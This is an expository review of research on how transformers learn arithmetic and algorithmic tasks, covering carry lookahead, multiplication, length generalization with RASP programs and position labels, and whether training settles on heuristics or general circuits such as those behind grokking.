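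Looking ahead is harder when a model adds more numbers. With four numbers, the carry from one column to the next can be as large as 3, so any column total ending in 7, 8 or 9 is ambiguous. This affects 30% of columns, compared with 10% when adding two numbers. With one solved example in the prompt, Gemma's accuracy on complete answers fell from 98% for two numbers to about 55% for four.

Llama-3-8B, which writes three digits per token, had no difficulty with any of the patterns in the table. The researchers then gave it six-digit sums, whose answers take two tokens. In 111,382 + 111,634, a carry starts in the tens and passes through the hundreds into the thousands, which belong to the first token. Accuracy on the thousands digit dropped sharply for sums of this kind. Baeumel and colleagues attribute this to the same one-digit lookahead. But since Llama handles such chains within a token,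 its limit seems to depend on which digits the next token contains. It must work out all the digits of that token at once, but apparently works out only part of what comes later.

Lookahead could also explain some of the close-carry errors in longer sums. Looking one column ahead fails only when the two digits there add up to exactly 9, which happens in 10 of every 19 close carries. In the other 9, the digits add up to 8 with a carry coming in or to 10 without one, so the digits alone determine whether the column produces a carry. Errors in these cases would suggest an imprecise estimate of the column's sum instead. Bie and colleagues count both kinds of error together, so separating them would be a useful next step.

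Models can avoid the problem by writing out their working from right to left. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) examines how Olmo-3-7B, an open model, uses carries when it does this. Dalton could read the carries from the model's activations with probes, but changing the activations rarely changed the carry. Dalton took pairs of sums with opposite carries into one column and swapped part of the activations, which should have altered just one digit of the answer. One of the two methods tried never gave exactly the predicted answer. The other did so in 12.5% of 64 pairs for the fully trained model and 1.6% for an earlier version.

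The carries that the model wrote down had more effect. Preventing the fully trained model from attending to a step that used a carry did no more damage than hiding a random step. Also hiding the previous step, where the model had worked out the carry, did more damage than hiding a random pair. This suggests that the model relies on its written working but can recover a carry from either step. Dalton cautions that the failed swaps may reflect the limits of the methods, and that hiding two steps also disturbed other digits. The model may therefore have an internal carry that nobody has yet found a reliable way to control.

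### An exact adder for one length

A transformer can learn to look ahead as far as necessary. In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained small two-layer transformers to add numbers of five, six or ten digits, with a separate network for each length. The networks were 99.9999% accurate, even though they wrote the leftmost digit first.

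The researchers worked out how. For each column, the network sorts the pair of digits into one of three classes:

- **yes**, if they add up to 10 or more and so must carry;
- **maybe**, if they add up to 9 and so carry only if something is carried in;
- **no**, if they add up to 8 or less.

It then combines the classes. A column carries if its class is "yes", or if its class is "maybe" and the column to its right carries. In 44,444 + 55,556, the units column is "yes" and the other four are "maybe", so the carry passes through every column and the answer begins with 1. The same few operations can therefore resolve any chain of columns that sum to 9.

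Several kinds of evidence support this account. In a network that adds five-digit numbers, the predictions depended on 36 combinations of a component and a token position. The activations at some of these fell into three clusters that matched the three classes, and replacing activations with their averages disrupted the expected parts of the calculation. An earlier one-layer network reached about 99% accuracy but could pass a carry across at most two columns, so it got sums such as 77,778 + 22,222 wrong.

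The training data may have mattered as much as the extra layer. Fewer than one in 20,000 random five-digit sums has a carry that passes through all five columns, so Quirke and colleagues added extra examples of these rare cases. Language models train on whatever sums people write, which does less to teach them how to handle a long row of 9s.

Parts of the circuit are also reusable. The researchers copied an addition network's weights into a larger network and trained it on a mixture of addition and subtraction. In one such network, addition used 42 of the 48 inserted combinations, and subtractions with positive answers used 40.

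But the circuit works for only one length. It ties each column's calculation to particular token positions, so one attention head may classify the hundreds at one token and the thousands at the next. Like the forty separate checks for balanced brackets, the method is exact within its range, but a network built for six digits has no part that handles a seventh. Extending the circuit requires changes such as different position encodings or writing the digits in reverse.

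A network that has learned to add short numbers can fail when the numbers are just one digit longer. *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* (2026) describes small networks trained on two-digit sums and then tested on three-digit ones. It also tests two-digit sums in a three-digit layout, to separate the effect of an unfamiliar format from that of unfamiliar arithmetic. The errors that remained in the later stages depended on the carries into the upper columns.

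### The middle digits of a product

Multiplication is harder because each digit of the answer can depend on many pairs of digits. Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, found that GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly only 59% of the time. They also trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications. It became almost perfect on numbers of the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones, even when its training examples included the intermediate steps.

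To explain the models' correct answers, Dziri and colleagues broke each multiplication into steps and checked how often the same steps, with the same numbers, had appeared in training. Steps from correctly answered problems had appeared much more often than steps from wrongly answered ones. They conclude that the models match familiar pieces instead of applying a general method. This is plausible, but a model with a general method and an incomplete multiplication table would also do better on familiar pieces.

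When the model correctly answered four-digit by two-digit multiplication problems, a size absent from the training set, its written working contained at least one mistake 82.3% of the time. The written steps therefore can't fully explain how the model reached those answers. Dziri and colleagues suspect that it had memorized many products during its original training, but it may also have calculated part of the answer without using what it wrote.

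Researchers have also found that models learn shortcuts for the first and last digits of a product. The last digit depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, so 1,234 × 5,678 must end in 2 because 4 × 8 = 32. The first digits of the two numbers give a good estimate of the product's first digit, but no such shortcut exists for the middle digits.

If aᵢ and bⱼ are the digits of the two numbers, counted from the right starting at 0, the total for column k is

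Tₖ = (sum of aᵢ × bⱼ for all i + j = k) + carry from column k − 1

The answer's digit is the last digit of Tₖ, and the remaining digits carry into the next column. For 12 × 34, the units column is 2 × 4 = 8. The tens column is 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10, which leaves 0 and carries 1. The hundreds column is 1 × 3 + 1 = 4, so the answer is 408. With two four-digit numbers, the thousands column needs four products, and the carry into it depends on six more.

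In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) studied multiplication in small transformers that wrote the units digit first and so did not have to look ahead for carries. After ordinary training, a two-layer network got about 81% of individual digits right but less than 1% of complete answers. It quickly learned the two rightmost digits and the leftmost one, and later the hundreds digit. Neither it nor a twelve-layer network learned the remaining four digits.

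The same two-layer design reached 100% with a different kind of training. At first the examples included the full working, and after each pass through the data the researchers removed a few more tokens of it, until only the question and answer remained. The network learned to do the steps internally. Its first layer combined pairs of digits and stored the results at earlier token positions, and its second layer collected the results it needed for each digit of the answer.

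Ordinary training failed even though the network had the capacity for a working method. Bai and colleagues attribute the failure to long-range dependencies, meaning that the network must combine digits from many places. When they added a second training objective, which trained the network to represent the intermediate total Tₖ as it wrote each digit, accuracy rose to 99% without any written working. This confirmed that help with the intermediate totals was enough. Ordinary training probably gets stuck because the network's predictions barely improve until its calculation includes nearly all the products. If it omits even one product from a column, the last digit of the total may be anything.

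Scale may still help, even though the larger network failed. The networks trained on 80,800 examples, about one in a thousand of the possible pairs. Bai and colleagues also cite a model with two billion weights that reached 95% after fine-tuning.

*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) disputes the diagnosis, arguing that the distances come from writing the digits in a line, as transformers require, and not from multiplication. When the products of all pairs of digits are arranged in a two-dimensional grid, each step needs only neighbouring entries, and a network with 321 adjustable numbers is enough. This is good evidence that the steps are simple. But the person who arranges the grid has already decided which digits to multiply and where to put the results, which is much of what Bai and colleagues' transformers had to learn.

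## Making a learned procedure work on longer inputs

The exact adder that Quirke and colleagues studied works for only one length of number, but a transformer's design doesn't require this limit. A transformer applies the same weights at every position, and an attention head can compare ten tokens or ten thousand. A network can therefore learn a procedure from short inputs that also works on longer ones. Researchers call this length generalization, and it happens on some tasks but not others.

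### Short programs in a transformer's own language

In one counting task, a network is given two numbers, such as 2 and 5, and must write 2, 3, 4, 5 and then stop. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) found in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* that transformers trained on sequences of up to 60 numbers were almost perfect on sequences of 150. A simple procedure works at any length, which is to write the first number, keep adding one, and stop at the second number. The training sequences started and ended anywhere between 0 and 155, so the networks could learn which number follows each one, and the longer test sequences were new only in length.

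To explain why some tasks work like this, the researchers used RASP, a small programming language whose instructions match what transformer layers can do. Some instructions change each token's information separately, like an MLP block. Others compare each token with earlier ones and gather information from those that match, like an attention head. RASP has no loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. The researchers' version, RASP-L, also bans most arithmetic on positions. A program can compare two positions or move to the next or previous one, but it can't jump to the token halfway along the input.

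They conjecture that a transformer will probably generalize to longer inputs under three conditions:

1. A single transformer can solve the task at every length.
2. A short RASP-L program describes how.
3. The training data are varied enough that no shorter program fits them but fails on longer inputs.

The third condition excludes heuristics that work only within the training range. For example, when all the counting sequences in training had the same length, the networks did not generalize at all. A program that always stops after a fixed number of tokens would also fit this data.

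The conjecture matched the results on all seven main tasks. The researchers could write short programs for counting, sorting, finding the most common symbol and copying a string without repeated symbols, and networks generalized on all four. The researchers could not write short programs for addition, parity or copying a string with repeats, and networks failed on all three. To copy a string without repeats, such as `acdb`, a network can search the original string for the symbol it just wrote and write the one that follows. This doesn't work for `abaab`, where `a` is sometimes followed by `b` and sometimes by `a`, so the network must keep track of its position.

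Which programs count as short depends on the type of network. In one experiment, a transformer learned to detect whether all the bits in a twenty-bit string were 1s. The last five bits were always 1s in training, so the network could have ignored them. It still gave the right answer whenever the only 0 was in those five bits. Searching the whole string for a 0 takes one line of RASP-L, while skipping the last five positions would take a longer program. A rival measure of simplicity, based on polynomials, wrongly predicts that the network would ignore the last five bits.

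Zhou, Bradley and colleagues present the conjecture as a way to predict behaviour, not as a claim about what the weights compute. They can't calculate the shortest program for a task or say how far a network will generalize. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) objects that a short program may still be hard to learn, because a large transformer with random starting weights mixes many computations and may not learn the useful one.

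### Why ordinary addition fits badly

Suppose a network reads `54+37=` with one digit per token. To write the tens digit of the answer, it must find the 5 and the 3, which are three tokens apart. In a sum of two fifty-digit numbers, matching digits are 51 tokens apart. A rule such as "look three tokens back" therefore works at only one length, and a rule that works at every length needs arithmetic on positions, which RASP-L does not allow. The network must also work out every relevant carry before it writes the first digit.

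Index hints solve the first problem by putting a letter before each digit to mark its column. The sum becomes `a5b4+a3b7`. To write the digit for column `b`, the network finds the earlier `b`s and reads the digits that follow them. This is the same matching operation that copies a string that has no repeats.

Reversing the answer solves the second problem. The network now writes `b1a9`, starting with the units. For each new digit, it can work out the carry from the previous column alone. Even when the two digits in that column add up to 9, the answer digit already written shows whether there is a carry, because it is 0 with a carry and 9 without one. The network therefore no longer has to look ahead through the long rows of 9s that make ordinary addition hard.

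Zhou, Bradley and colleagues tested this on 50-digit sums with the longest possible chain of carries, like 381 + 619 = 1000 for three digits. With hints and reversed answers, most of their 20 runs were perfect once the training numbers went beyond 40 digits, but none generalized with hints and the usual digit order. On random sums, which rarely have long chains, hints were enough with either order. Testing only on random sums would therefore not have distinguished a procedure that carries correctly over any distance from one that doesn't.

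### What a counting program can and cannot do

*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) proved a formal version of the conjecture. It used C-RASP, another relative of RASP, whose programs count the earlier positions that meet some condition, then add, subtract and compare the counts. The two-layer bracket check described earlier can be written as a C-RASP program because it only counts brackets and compares the counts, and the same program works for strings of any length.

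The theorem concerns an idealized learner that is given every input up to half of some maximum length and chooses the simplest transformer that fits them, by a particular measure. If a C-RASP program solves the task, the chosen transformer will be correct on all inputs up to the maximum length, provided that maximum is large enough. The program may use position only in limited ways, such as looking at the previous token or at every third token.

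The researchers also proved that no such program can add numbers of every length. They split the input into two halves, each containing one of the numbers. The program passes something like a fixed set of counts between the halves, so the amount of information it can pass grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. But the answer depends on every digit of the first number. Going from 100 digits to 1,000 therefore requires ten times as much information, while the amount the program can pass increases only by a constant.

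Index hints don't remove this limit if the set of letters is fixed, because they only work for numbers with no more columns than there are letters.

Huang, Yang and colleagues trained transformers on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of 101 to 150. Of 17 simple formal languages (sets of strings that follow a fixed rule), they found programs for 13 and proved that the other four had none. The transformers generalized on the 13 and failed on the other four. One of the four looks trivial, since the network only has to tell whether the last symbol other than `e` in a string of `a`, `b` and `e` was a `b`. A recurrent network can do this by keeping the latest `a` or `b` in memory. For each task, the researchers tried different network settings until one worked well up to length 100, so a success shows that some network generalized, not that most would.

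The theory has since become the standard one, but research in 2026 has made its limits clearer. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) notes that the guarantees still assume an idealized learner. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) studies how long the training inputs must be to tell two programs apart. For example, a program that accepts only the string made of exactly a million copies of `a` can be short, because the number takes just 20 binary digits to write. But only that million-symbol string can distinguish it from a program that rejects everything. For a restricted form of C-RASP, the paper proves that the necessary length can grow exponentially with the size of the program, but no faster.

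*Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) reports that no method can calculate the necessary training length for C-RASP in general, but still calls the framework the most predictive one available. A researcher may therefore know that a network will eventually generalize without knowing whether any practical amount of training is enough.

### Programs recovered from trained networks

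A network could behave as the theory predicts without containing the program. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) tried to extract the programs from small trained transformers.

Their method first rewrites the whole network as a program in a RASP-like language. The rewriting is exact if a fixed rescaling can replace the network's normalization steps, which rescale the residual stream. For a four-layer network that finds the most common symbol in a string, the program would have 16,201,616 lines. The researchers then removed everything that had little effect on the network's answers and, where they could, replaced learned tables of numbers with simple named operations. This left three lines, which tally the symbols and choose the one with the highest total.

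The program recovered from a network trained on brackets nested up to four deep is also recognisable. It spreads attention evenly over the string, which gives the proportions of opening brackets, closing brackets and start markers. It allows a closing bracket when opening brackets outnumber closing ones, and lets the string end when the two are equal. It allows another opening bracket when the difference is less than four times the number of start markers. Every string has one start marker, so this checks that the depth is below four even though attention gives only proportions.

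The researchers counted a recovery as successful if the program matched the network's output on at least 90% of test inputs. They recovered programs for all eight algorithmic tasks and 9 of the 14 formal languages on which networks generalized to longer inputs. They recovered none for the three algorithmic tasks and three languages on which networks failed to generalize.

The successes are good evidence that training can produce a short procedure. The failures are weaker evidence of heuristics, since the method also failed on five languages where the network did generalize. For one of those networks, trained on brackets nested up to three deep, the method failed because the network's normalization couldn't be simplified, which is little evidence of how the network counts.

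### Repairing position

Many transformers add a learned vector to each token to represent its position. If no training input is longer than 50 tokens, the vector for position 51 keeps its random starting values, so the network receives noise at that position. A simple fix is to start each training example at a random position in a longer range, so that every vector is trained. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues did this, as did both Huang teams. It isn't enough for addition, where the network must also match digits in different numbers.

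A network can also work without position vectors. Each token in a language model can attend only to earlier tokens, so the network can infer some information about order. Omitting position vectors removes the untrained ones but doesn't ensure that the network learns a general method. The sorting networks of Gatmiry and colleagues had no position vectors, and whether they could sort longer lists still depended on their starting weights.

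Another fix is to train the network with increasing position numbers drawn at random from a range that exceeds the test length, so it sees large numbers and gaps before testing. *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (Zhou, Alon and colleagues, 2024) combined this method with index hints, reversed digits and FIRE, an encoding that learns how attention should depend on the distance between tokens. Randomization improved results with FIRE but worsened them with another encoding, so it doesn't always help.

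Abacus embeddings and position coupling address the matching of digits directly by giving digits of equal place value the same position label. Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024), in *Position Coupling*, illustrate this with 653 + 49 = 702. They add zeros so that the columns line up, and reverse the answer, so the network sees `653+049=2070`. If the labels happen to start at 6 for the first digit of each number, they are as follows:

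| Place | First number | Second number | Answer | Shared label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 3 | 9 | 2 | 8 |
| Tens | 5 | 4 | 0 | 7 |
| Hundreds | 6 | 0 | 7 | 6 |
| Thousands | | | 0 | 5 |

If the tens digits are labelled 7, an attention head can use that label to find the digits to add, however far apart they are. The labels start at a random number in training, so the network learns to use every label.

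*Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings* (McLeish, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) introduced Abacus embeddings, which follow the same principle. The paper reverses every number and labels each digit by its position from the start of its number, so the numbers need no extra zeros.

These methods greatly extended addition in 2023 and 2024:

| Method | Training numbers | Test numbers | Accuracy | Basis |
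|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index hints, reversed answer | Over 40 digits | 50 digits, longest carries | Most runs perfect | 20 runs |
| Index hints, reversed digits, FIRE, randomized positions | Up to 40 digits | 100 digits | Over 98% | Best of 10 runs |
| Abacus embeddings | Up to 20 digits | Longer numbers, up to 100 digits | 92.9% | Average of 3 runs |
| Position coupling | Up to 30 digits | 200 digits | Over 95% | Median of 8 runs |

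The last column matters as much as the accuracy. All ten FIRE networks were perfect on numbers of the lengths they had trained on, and their training errors were almost equally low, but they differed widely on longer numbers. Nobody could have told from the training results alone which networks had learned a general method. According to McLeish and colleagues, accuracy in that experiment ranged from nearly perfect on 100-digit numbers to 0% on 90-digit numbers. The order of the training examples also mattered, although some starting weights worked well with every order tried.

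Averages and medians are better evidence of a reliable method, but Cho and colleagues also helped their networks by reporting the version from each training run that had the lowest error on 200-digit sums. The networks never trained on numbers that long.

The network can't use a label that it wasn't trained on, so the range of labels still limits how long its inputs can be. In the Abacus experiments, labels started anywhere from 1 to 100, so training on numbers of up to 20 digits and their sums used labels up to about 120. The longest numbers that the networks could add also had about 120 digits. Widening the range of starting labels can raise this limit.

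In sorting, labels for place value help a network compare longer numbers but don't help it search a longer list. McLeish and colleagues trained networks to sort up to ten numbers of up to ten digits each. When tested on numbers of up to 30 digits, networks with Abacus embeddings reached 69% accuracy, compared with 55% for those with FIRE. On lists of up to 30 numbers, accuracy was 10% with Abacus embeddings and 21% with FIRE.

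### Giving the network more steps

Some tasks need more steps as the input gets longer, however the tokens are labeled. A looped transformer can take more steps by running the same layers several times. In the connectivity networks that Ye and colleagues studied, each layer triples the length of the paths a network can follow, so extra passes could let it follow longer paths without adding weights.

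McLeish and colleagues combined loops with input injection, which adds the original input again at later layers. This raised the accuracy of Abacus networks on longer sums from 92.9% to 99.1%. The looped and ordinary networks they compared had the same total depth, so the loops didn't give the network more steps. Reusing the same weights may instead make a repeatable step easier to learn. On the hardest sorting test, with both longer lists and longer numbers, looped networks were the best at finding the smallest number (69%) but the worst at sorting the whole list (3%).

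A network can also write down its intermediate results, so that each new token requires only one more step. For parity, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues labelled each bit and had the network write the label of every 1, followed by a plus sign if the number of 1s so far was even or a minus sign if it was odd. With the bits 0, 0, 1, 1, 0 labelled `a` to `e`, it writes `+c-d+`. The last sign gives the parity of all the earlier bits, so the network never has to count the whole string. Every run trained on strings of up to 40 bits was perfect on strings of 50, but only some of the runs trained on strings of up to 30 were.

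Written steps can also make a task harder. When networks had to find the most common symbol in a string, writing out steps that would seem natural to a person made them less accurate on longer strings. The researchers attribute this to the steps having no short RASP-L program, although the original task had one.

*Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs* (2024) describes a general format for written steps, based on the Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that changes a string a little at a time. The network writes out the whole string after each change, so most of its work is copying. The paper proves that transformers can run most such programs, provided that no sequence of *n* tokens appears twice in the input, where *n* is a fixed number. The network copies by matching short sequences, so repeated ones, as in a number with a long row of zeros, could cause errors.

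### Training on longer or related problems

The range of training lengths strongly affects how far a network generalizes. Cho and colleagues used position coupling to train networks on addition. Networks trained on numbers of up to 10 digits could add 70-digit numbers, those trained on up to 20 digits could add 135-digit numbers, and those trained on up to 30 digits could add 200-digit numbers, the longest tested in this comparison.

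Variety in the difficulty of training examples matters, as well as their length. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues sampled training sums so that long and short chains of carries were equally common. With this training and index hints, networks that wrote the leftmost digit first generalized even to sums with the longest chains of carries, on which they had failed before. The heuristic of looking only a few columns ahead no longer fitted the training data.

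Training on longer examples of related tasks can partly replace training on longer examples of the task itself. In *Extrapolation by Association* (2025), networks were trained on reversed addition only up to 16 digits, but on two related tasks, one without carries and one with only the carries, up to 32 digits. Some networks could then add numbers of 17 to 32 digits. But accuracy in this range fluctuated during training and varied greatly between five sets of starting weights with the same data. Beyond 32 digits, accuracy remained low, so the related tasks extended the range but did not produce a procedure that works at every length.

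A network that generalizes a little could also create its own longer examples by solving slightly harder problems, training on its answers and repeating the process. This would require filtering out wrong answers, or each round would train the network on mistakes from the previous one.

### How much of the algorithm the designer supplies

A designer who labels digits by place value does part of the addition for the network. Zhou, Alon and colleagues divide the task into finding the right digits and adding them with the carry. They consider the second part easier because it has only a finite set of possible inputs. With ten choices for each of the two digits and two for the carry, a table of 200 entries covers them all. Finding the digits changes with the length of the numbers, but giving digits of the same place value the same label largely solves that part.

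Cho and colleagues describe their method as putting the known structure of a task into the transformer. The network must still learn, as they say, because it has to use the labels, learn the table and pass on the carries, and labels don't guarantee that it will. Networks with one to five layers performed similarly on long sums, but those with six did slightly worse. The researchers suspect that the larger networks learned shortcuts.

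Children get similar help when teachers show them how to line up the columns, but a child can also learn why the columns matter and apply the idea to an unfamiliar layout. The labelled networks are good evidence that training can find a step that works at any length when someone has arranged the problem around that step, but weak evidence that training would find the arrangement. The programs that Huang, Bakalova and colleagues recovered for sorting and copying are better evidence of that, because nobody had marked which tokens belonged together.

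### What has reached general language models

Some of these repairs are already part of ordinary language-model training. Developers fill the model's input with many separate texts, so the same kind of problem appears at many positions, and a short sum rarely falls at a position the model wasn't trained on. Models trained to reason also write intermediate steps, which is probably the most widely used remedy. Using a tool that runs code goes further, because the network no longer does the calculation.

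Labels for place value are harder to adopt. McLeish and colleagues showed that Abacus embeddings improve addition when combined with rotary encoding, which most leading open models used in 2024, but they did not test the embeddings on natural language. Position coupling requires someone to specify which tokens correspond, and ordinary text has no fixed columns. Bie and colleagues found misaligned digits in models from 2024 and 2025, which suggests that general models still had the problem these labels address.

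Huang, Bakalova and colleagues doubt that a short program could describe a whole language model, but such a model might still contain short procedures for particular tasks. The program they recovered for copying a string matches an attention pattern that other researchers have found in real language models. The team has not yet tried to extract programs from such models.

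## Does training usually settle on heuristics?

Researchers have now examined networks on enough algorithmic tasks to compare what training produced in each:

| Task | Network | Solution | Main evidence | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short arithmetic | Llama 3, Pythia, GPT-J | Many partial rules, perhaps organised around circles | Removing the neurons for a prompt's rules breaks the answer | Some sums within the normal range |
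| Modular addition | One-layer transformer | Compact algorithm | A few frequencies carry almost the whole answer | Almost nowhere, given enough training pairs |
| Othello | Eight-layer transformer | Local rules for the board, nearly complete patterns for legal moves | Responses of single neurons | Some squares, until later layers correct them |
| Greatest common divisor | Small transformers | List of divisors | Wrong answers follow the list | Divisors missing from the list |
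| Long Collatz step | Small transformers | List of loop lengths | Wrong answers fit a wrong loop length | Long loops |
| Sorting | Two-layer transformers | One of two solutions, depending on starting weights | Removing the second attention layer | One solution fails on close numbers |
| Graph connectivity | Two-layer transformers | Counting neighbours, or following edges | Unusual test graphs | Separate chains when counting, long paths when following |
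| Addition at one length | Two-layer transformers | Exact carrying procedure | Activations match the three carry classes | Every other length |
| Long addition | General language models | Disputed | Errors at close carries and in alignment | More often as numbers get longer |

All of these networks can solve problems that were not in their training data, so none of them relies on memorization alone. They tend to fail on inputs that were rare in training, such as long loops, large prime divisors and long rows of 9s. Modular addition has no such inputs, because every pair of numbers is equally common and the same rule covers them all.

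Partial rules appear more often in the table than unified algorithms, but the cases are not a fair sample, so the count is less informative than the reasons for each outcome. Researchers are more likely to notice heuristics, because a simple rule in a single neuron is easier to recognise than a procedure spread over many parts. But researchers who want to study a clean algorithm can choose a small, regular task and adjust the training until one appears.

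### Why partial rules come early

Training tries to reduce a network's loss, which for a language model on one prompt is

loss = −ln p

where p is the probability that the model gives to the right token and ln is the natural logarithm. The unit is the nat. Suppose a model has to answer `226 - 68 =` and always spreads its probability evenly over the answers it has not ruled out. The three rules that singled out 158 then reduce the loss as follows:

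| Rules learned so far | Answers left | Loss in nats |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 6.9 |
| The result is between 150 and 179 | 30 | 3.4 |
| It also ends in 8 | 3 | 1.1 |
| It also leaves a remainder of 2 after division by 3 | 1 | 0 |

Each rule helps whether or not the model has the others. The last-digit rule saves 2.3 nats when it comes second. If it came first, it would save the same amount by cutting 1,000 possible answers to 100.

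A rule doesn't have to be fully formed to help. If it adds an amount w to the logits of the n answers it favours, a model that started with an even guess has the loss

loss = ln(n·eʷ + 1,000 − n) − w

At w = 0, the loss falls at a rate of 1 − n/1,000, which is 0.97 for the range rule and 0.9 for the last-digit rule. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes each weight in the direction that lowers the loss, so it strengthens both rules from the start.

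These figures somewhat overstate the benefit. Only about 5% of the subtractions that use numbers below 1,000 and don't give a negative result have results in that range, so the range rule lowers the average loss by about 0.2 nats. The model must also learn to detect the pattern, which is harder when the pattern depends on a remainder than when it depends on a rough size.

Partial progress on parity doesn't lower the loss, so training gets no signal that it was useful. If a network correctly combines nineteen of twenty random bits, the last bit can still change the answer, so the loss is 0.69 nats, the same as for a coin toss.

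Many exact procedures are less extreme than parity, because completing part of the procedure already lowers the loss. The first column of schoolbook subtraction gives the last digit, which alone lowers the loss by 2.3 nats, and in modular addition each frequency favours the right answer on its own. But the loss doesn't directly reward using the same step everywhere. A network with separate neurons for the units and the tens has the same loss as one that handles both with a shared mechanism, if they give the same answers. The calculation therefore explains why networks learn partial rules early, but it can't be used to predict whether they keep them.

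### Pythia during training

Nikankin and colleagues studied this in Pythia-6.9B because copies of the model from different stages of training are publicly available. They examined copies at intervals of 10,000 steps, from step 23,000, the first copy to do arithmetic well by Pythia's standards, to the final one at step 143,000.

The final set of heuristics appeared gradually. The researchers took the neurons that had a heuristic label at the end of training and checked how many already had the same label at each earlier checkpoint. The share rose steadily. Before training ended, these neurons accounted for an average of 79% of the heuristic neurons' contribution at each checkpoint. The rest came from neurons whose rules later disappeared or changed.

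The researchers also checked whether a different mechanism did the arithmetic earlier in training. Removing the neurons for a prompt's heuristics ruined accuracy at every checkpoint, so they conclude that heuristics were the main mechanism throughout.

This evidence leaves out the first 16% of training, when the model began to learn arithmetic. The removal experiment can detect only mechanisms that already affect the answers. In the modular addition network, the general algorithm grew for thousands of epochs before test accuracy jumped, and something similar could have been developing in Pythia when training stopped. Pythia is also a single model that never became good at addition or subtraction, so it can't show that the heuristics would have been permanent. Nikankin and colleagues suggest only that models may overfit to simple strategies they learn early, and say it is unclear whether regularization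 would help.

In at least one case, a heuristic faded during training. Ye and colleagues trained a one-layer network to find connections in random graphs with eight nodes. At first, the weights for following edges and the weights for counting neighbours both grew as a share of the total. Later, the share for following edges kept growing, while the share for counting neighbours, which is the heuristic, shrank.

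### When a general circuit wins

Grokking is the best-known example of training abandoning its first solution. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, attribute it to weight decay. With this penalty, training minimises

total loss = average of (−ln p) + (α/2) × (sum of squared weights)

where α is the strength of the weight decay. Once a network gets every training example right, it can still lower the first term by raising the logits of the right answers, but this usually requires larger weights, which raise the penalty. Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits with small weights. When two circuits both fit the training data, training can reduce the total loss by strengthening the more efficient one and weakening the other.

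Which circuit is more efficient depends on the amount of data. A memorizing circuit has to store each new example, while a general circuit already handles it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the general circuit has a fixed penalty of 100 and memorization adds 0.1 per example. Memorization then has the lower penalty below 1,000 examples, and the general circuit does above that. Grokking also requires the network to learn the general circuit more slowly than the memorizing one, since otherwise generalization would not be delayed.

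The researchers tested this on modular addition with p = 113. To measure how large the weights must be for memorization, they trained networks on random answers, which have no rule to learn. As the number of examples grew, these networks needed larger weights to produce the same logits. Networks that used the general algorithm needed weights of the same size regardless of the number of examples.

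The theory also predicted that a network could lose an algorithm it had already learned. Varma and colleagues trained networks on all the pairs until they were perfect, then continued training on only some of them. When the number of pairs still in training was below a threshold, accuracy on the rest fell sharply to nearly zero. The threshold was the same for different strengths of weight decay, as the theory predicts, because weight decay penalises both circuits. This "ungrokking" is strong evidence that the amount of data matters, because these networks had already learned the algorithm and only had to keep it.

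Near the threshold, a network might keep a mixture of both circuits. Of 200 training runs on 1,500 to 2,050 pairs, at least six ended with intermediate accuracy on new pairs. The researchers say their theory allows this result but doesn't require it.

"Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency" attributes grokking to weight decay, which favours efficient circuits. This explanation is incomplete because grokking can also happen without weight decay, although it is slower and often harder to produce. The paper speculates that gradient descent also favours efficient circuits in some other way.

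### When heuristics already generalize

Varma and colleagues' theory assumes that a network either memorizes or generalizes, but heuristics fall between the two. A range rule that is right about a new subtraction doesn't need to change, so, like a general algorithm, it doesn't need larger weights for every new example. If a bag of heuristics is right 97% of the time and the network memorizes the exceptions, only 3% of new examples require larger weights. It could therefore take a much larger training set before a general circuit needs smaller weights than the heuristics do.

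It might never come if the network sees most examples only once, as language models do in pretraining, their main training on large amounts of text. Storing an exception is then useless unless it appears again. The network simply gets some rare cases wrong, and those cases provide the only pressure to improve accuracy. (Short sums may be common enough in ordinary text to repeat many times, so training on arithmetic is not strictly a single pass.)

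Weight decay could still favour an algorithm if the bag of heuristics needed larger weights than the algorithm. This is plausible when the bag contains thousands of neurons, but Varma and colleagues measured only memorization and the general algorithm. They also say that efficiency is harder to define in realistic models, where many circuits contribute to each prediction and none fits the training data perfectly.

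Experiments with new examples at every step show that networks can keep a solution that fails on some inputs without memorizing anything. Gatmiry and colleagues trained their sorting networks for 60,000 steps with 4,096 new sequences at each step, about 246 million in total. The networks sorted perfectly early on, yet at the end of training many still had the solution that fails on close numbers. Both solutions had almost no loss on typical sequences, so replacing one with the other would barely have changed the loss.

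*Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) nevertheless reports grokking during the pretraining of a seven-billion-weight language model that was trained on most of its data about once. The model was a mixture of experts, which means it sent each token through only some of its parts. Grokking occurred at different times for different groups of data, so a model could in principle replace its heuristics for one topic while keeping them for another.

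Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, criticize earlier research on grokking in large mixture-of-experts models. They object that it tested the models after further fine-tuning and defined grokking by training loss, without held-out examples. They instead use pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks". A model is right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability.

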